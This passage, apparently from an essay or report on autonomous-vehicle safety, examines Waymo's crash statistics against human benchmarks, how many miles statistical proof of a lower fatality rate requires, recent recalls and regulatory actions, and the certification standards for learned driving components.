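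Bloomfield and Rushby describe a range of approaches, from placing no trust in the learned parts and relying on guards around them to trying to show that the learned parts themselves deserve trust. Public descriptions suggest that today's driverless cars are closer to the second end, and that the main evidence for their safety is how well they drive.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

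| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require, and the human figures come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo counts every crash its cars were in, regardless of fault. It weights the human rates toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which matters because crash rates vary widely by place. For example, the human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

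The most debatable step is correcting for the 32% of injury crashes that Waymo estimates people never report to the police. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

Judging by the percentages, the figure for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. With a count of three, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from roughly 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be as low as 85%. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time, so the count may rise.

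*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent comparison by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

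Deciding what a reasonable person would report takes judgement, and IIHS says the federal data are not good enough to monitor a much larger fleet. But the result is close to Waymo's own, and the researchers have no stake in the company. The study is also relevant to tolerance, because cars that often braked for nothing should be hit from behind more often, yet other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones.

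Critics mostly question how far these results extend. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects the claim. Comparing rates from different cities is risky in any case, since they differ between San Francisco and Phoenix.

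### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

None of these comparisons covers deaths alone. According to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study cited by Jackson and colleagues, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers.

Human drivers in the US caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so let $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ be the probability of a death in any one mile. If a fleet were exactly that dangerous, the probability of driving $n$ miles without a death would be $(1-p)^n$. To rule this out with 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5%:

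$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

When Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2021, Waymo claimed 20 million miles. It has now driven almost exactly the required distance, but the calculation requires that nobody died. Each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
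|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a red light in San Francisco, killing a passenger in one of them. Shaban reports that an empty Waymo was among the six vehicles struck and that nobody blamed it for the crash. In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas threw a pedestrian into the lane of another empty Waymo, and the pedestrian later died. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) cites Waymo's statement that its car had detected him entering the road 150 feet ahead and had already slowed from 24 to 5 mph. The car stopped after the impact and did not drive on, as the Cruise car had in 2023.

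A fair comparison would count every vehicle involved in a fatal crash, for both Waymo and human drivers. The San Francisco death should count even though the Waymo car was standing at a light, because the human rate also includes deaths in which most of the vehicles involved were blameless. Leaving such cases out for Waymo alone would bias the comparison in its favor. Counting every vehicle raises the human rate above 1.09 and lowers the mileage needed.

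A fleet with the average human death rate would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, but by chance it would have one or none about a fifth of the time. Waymo accepts that it does not yet have enough miles for a statistical claim about deaths. Its large reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but that is an inference from one kind of crash to another.

Measuring the fatality rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) makes the same point about trends. Bloomfield and Rushby report that many people want driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing that they are even 100 times safer would take 27.5 billion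 miles without a death.

### When the software changes

The calculation also assumes that $p$ stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. At 5 million miles a week, a fleet would need 55 weeks on a single version to reach 275 million. The safety engineer Philip Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo might need 20 years without a death, when it was giving about 50,000 rides a week. The fleet has since grown much faster than that estimate allowed for. Koopman also objected that such calculations assume no update ever introduces a new defect, and that objection still applies.

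Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool different versions of a technology, and that it evaluates each release separately before using it. The pooled record is good evidence about the process that produces and approves releases, but much weaker evidence about the current release, because a new fault could be too rare to noticeably change the average.

Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the violations happened after Waymo installed the fix, and in November 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The trusted base for obeying the school bus law included a remote assistant. In one incident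 in Austin, described by the NTSB, an assistant in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt from the car, which then drove past the bus while its stop arms were out.

A lidar monitor would not have helped, because the road beside the bus was clear. Police signals raise the same problem. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a car that stopped for an officer in May 2026, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, then drove on and collided with a vehicle that had been hidden from view. The same article lists 11 incidents on freeways with closed lanes in October and November, none of which caused a crash.

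In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". Waymo linked the stoppage to construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order does not contradict the crash figures, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and an excellent record on city streets does not show that a fleet is ready for them.

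### What certifiers accept

If mileage cannot show whether a system is safe, certifiers also have to look at its design. Schneier notes in *AI vs. Human Drivers* that the RAND study argued for evidence beyond crash-rate comparisons.

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for runtime assurance last revised in 2021, is the closest thing aviation has to official guidance for building a small trusted base. It lets an aircraft use a complex function that engineers cannot fully assure, as long as a monitor checks it and a switch can transfer control to a recovery function. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function all need full assurance, and so do the data they rely on. Learned perception generally cannot supply data with that level of assurance, though conventional navigation can.

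For cars, ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A, the least demanding, to D. Its second edition, from 2018, allows engineers to split a requirement between independent parts. They can divide a grade D requirement into C and A, or into B and B, or assign all of D to one part and only ordinary quality management to the other. The last option fits a design that pairs a verified monitor with an untrusted controller. Each part must be able to meet the original safety requirement alone, and engineers have to show that no shared cause can make both fail. The whole system must still meet the grade D limits on random hardware faults.

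Using a split into B and B to approve two learned detectors requires showing that they fail independently, which is difficult. ISO 26262 also deals with malfunctions, but a network that misses a white truck may be working as its developers built it. Harm from such limitations is covered by a separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022). Developers following it search for scenes that cause failures and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but this does not guarantee safety.

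ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to machine learning in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard. Developers who follow it define what the learned part has to achieve, justify their choice of training and test data, track its performance on the road, and argue in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can use measures such as monitors and redundant channels, but they can also base the case for a learned detector mainly on data and tests.

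None of this is required to put a driverless car on American roads. US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA intervenes when a defect appears. California, however, requires a permit, and its freeway order shows that the state can restrict a fleet after problems emerge, whatever the fleet's average crash rate.
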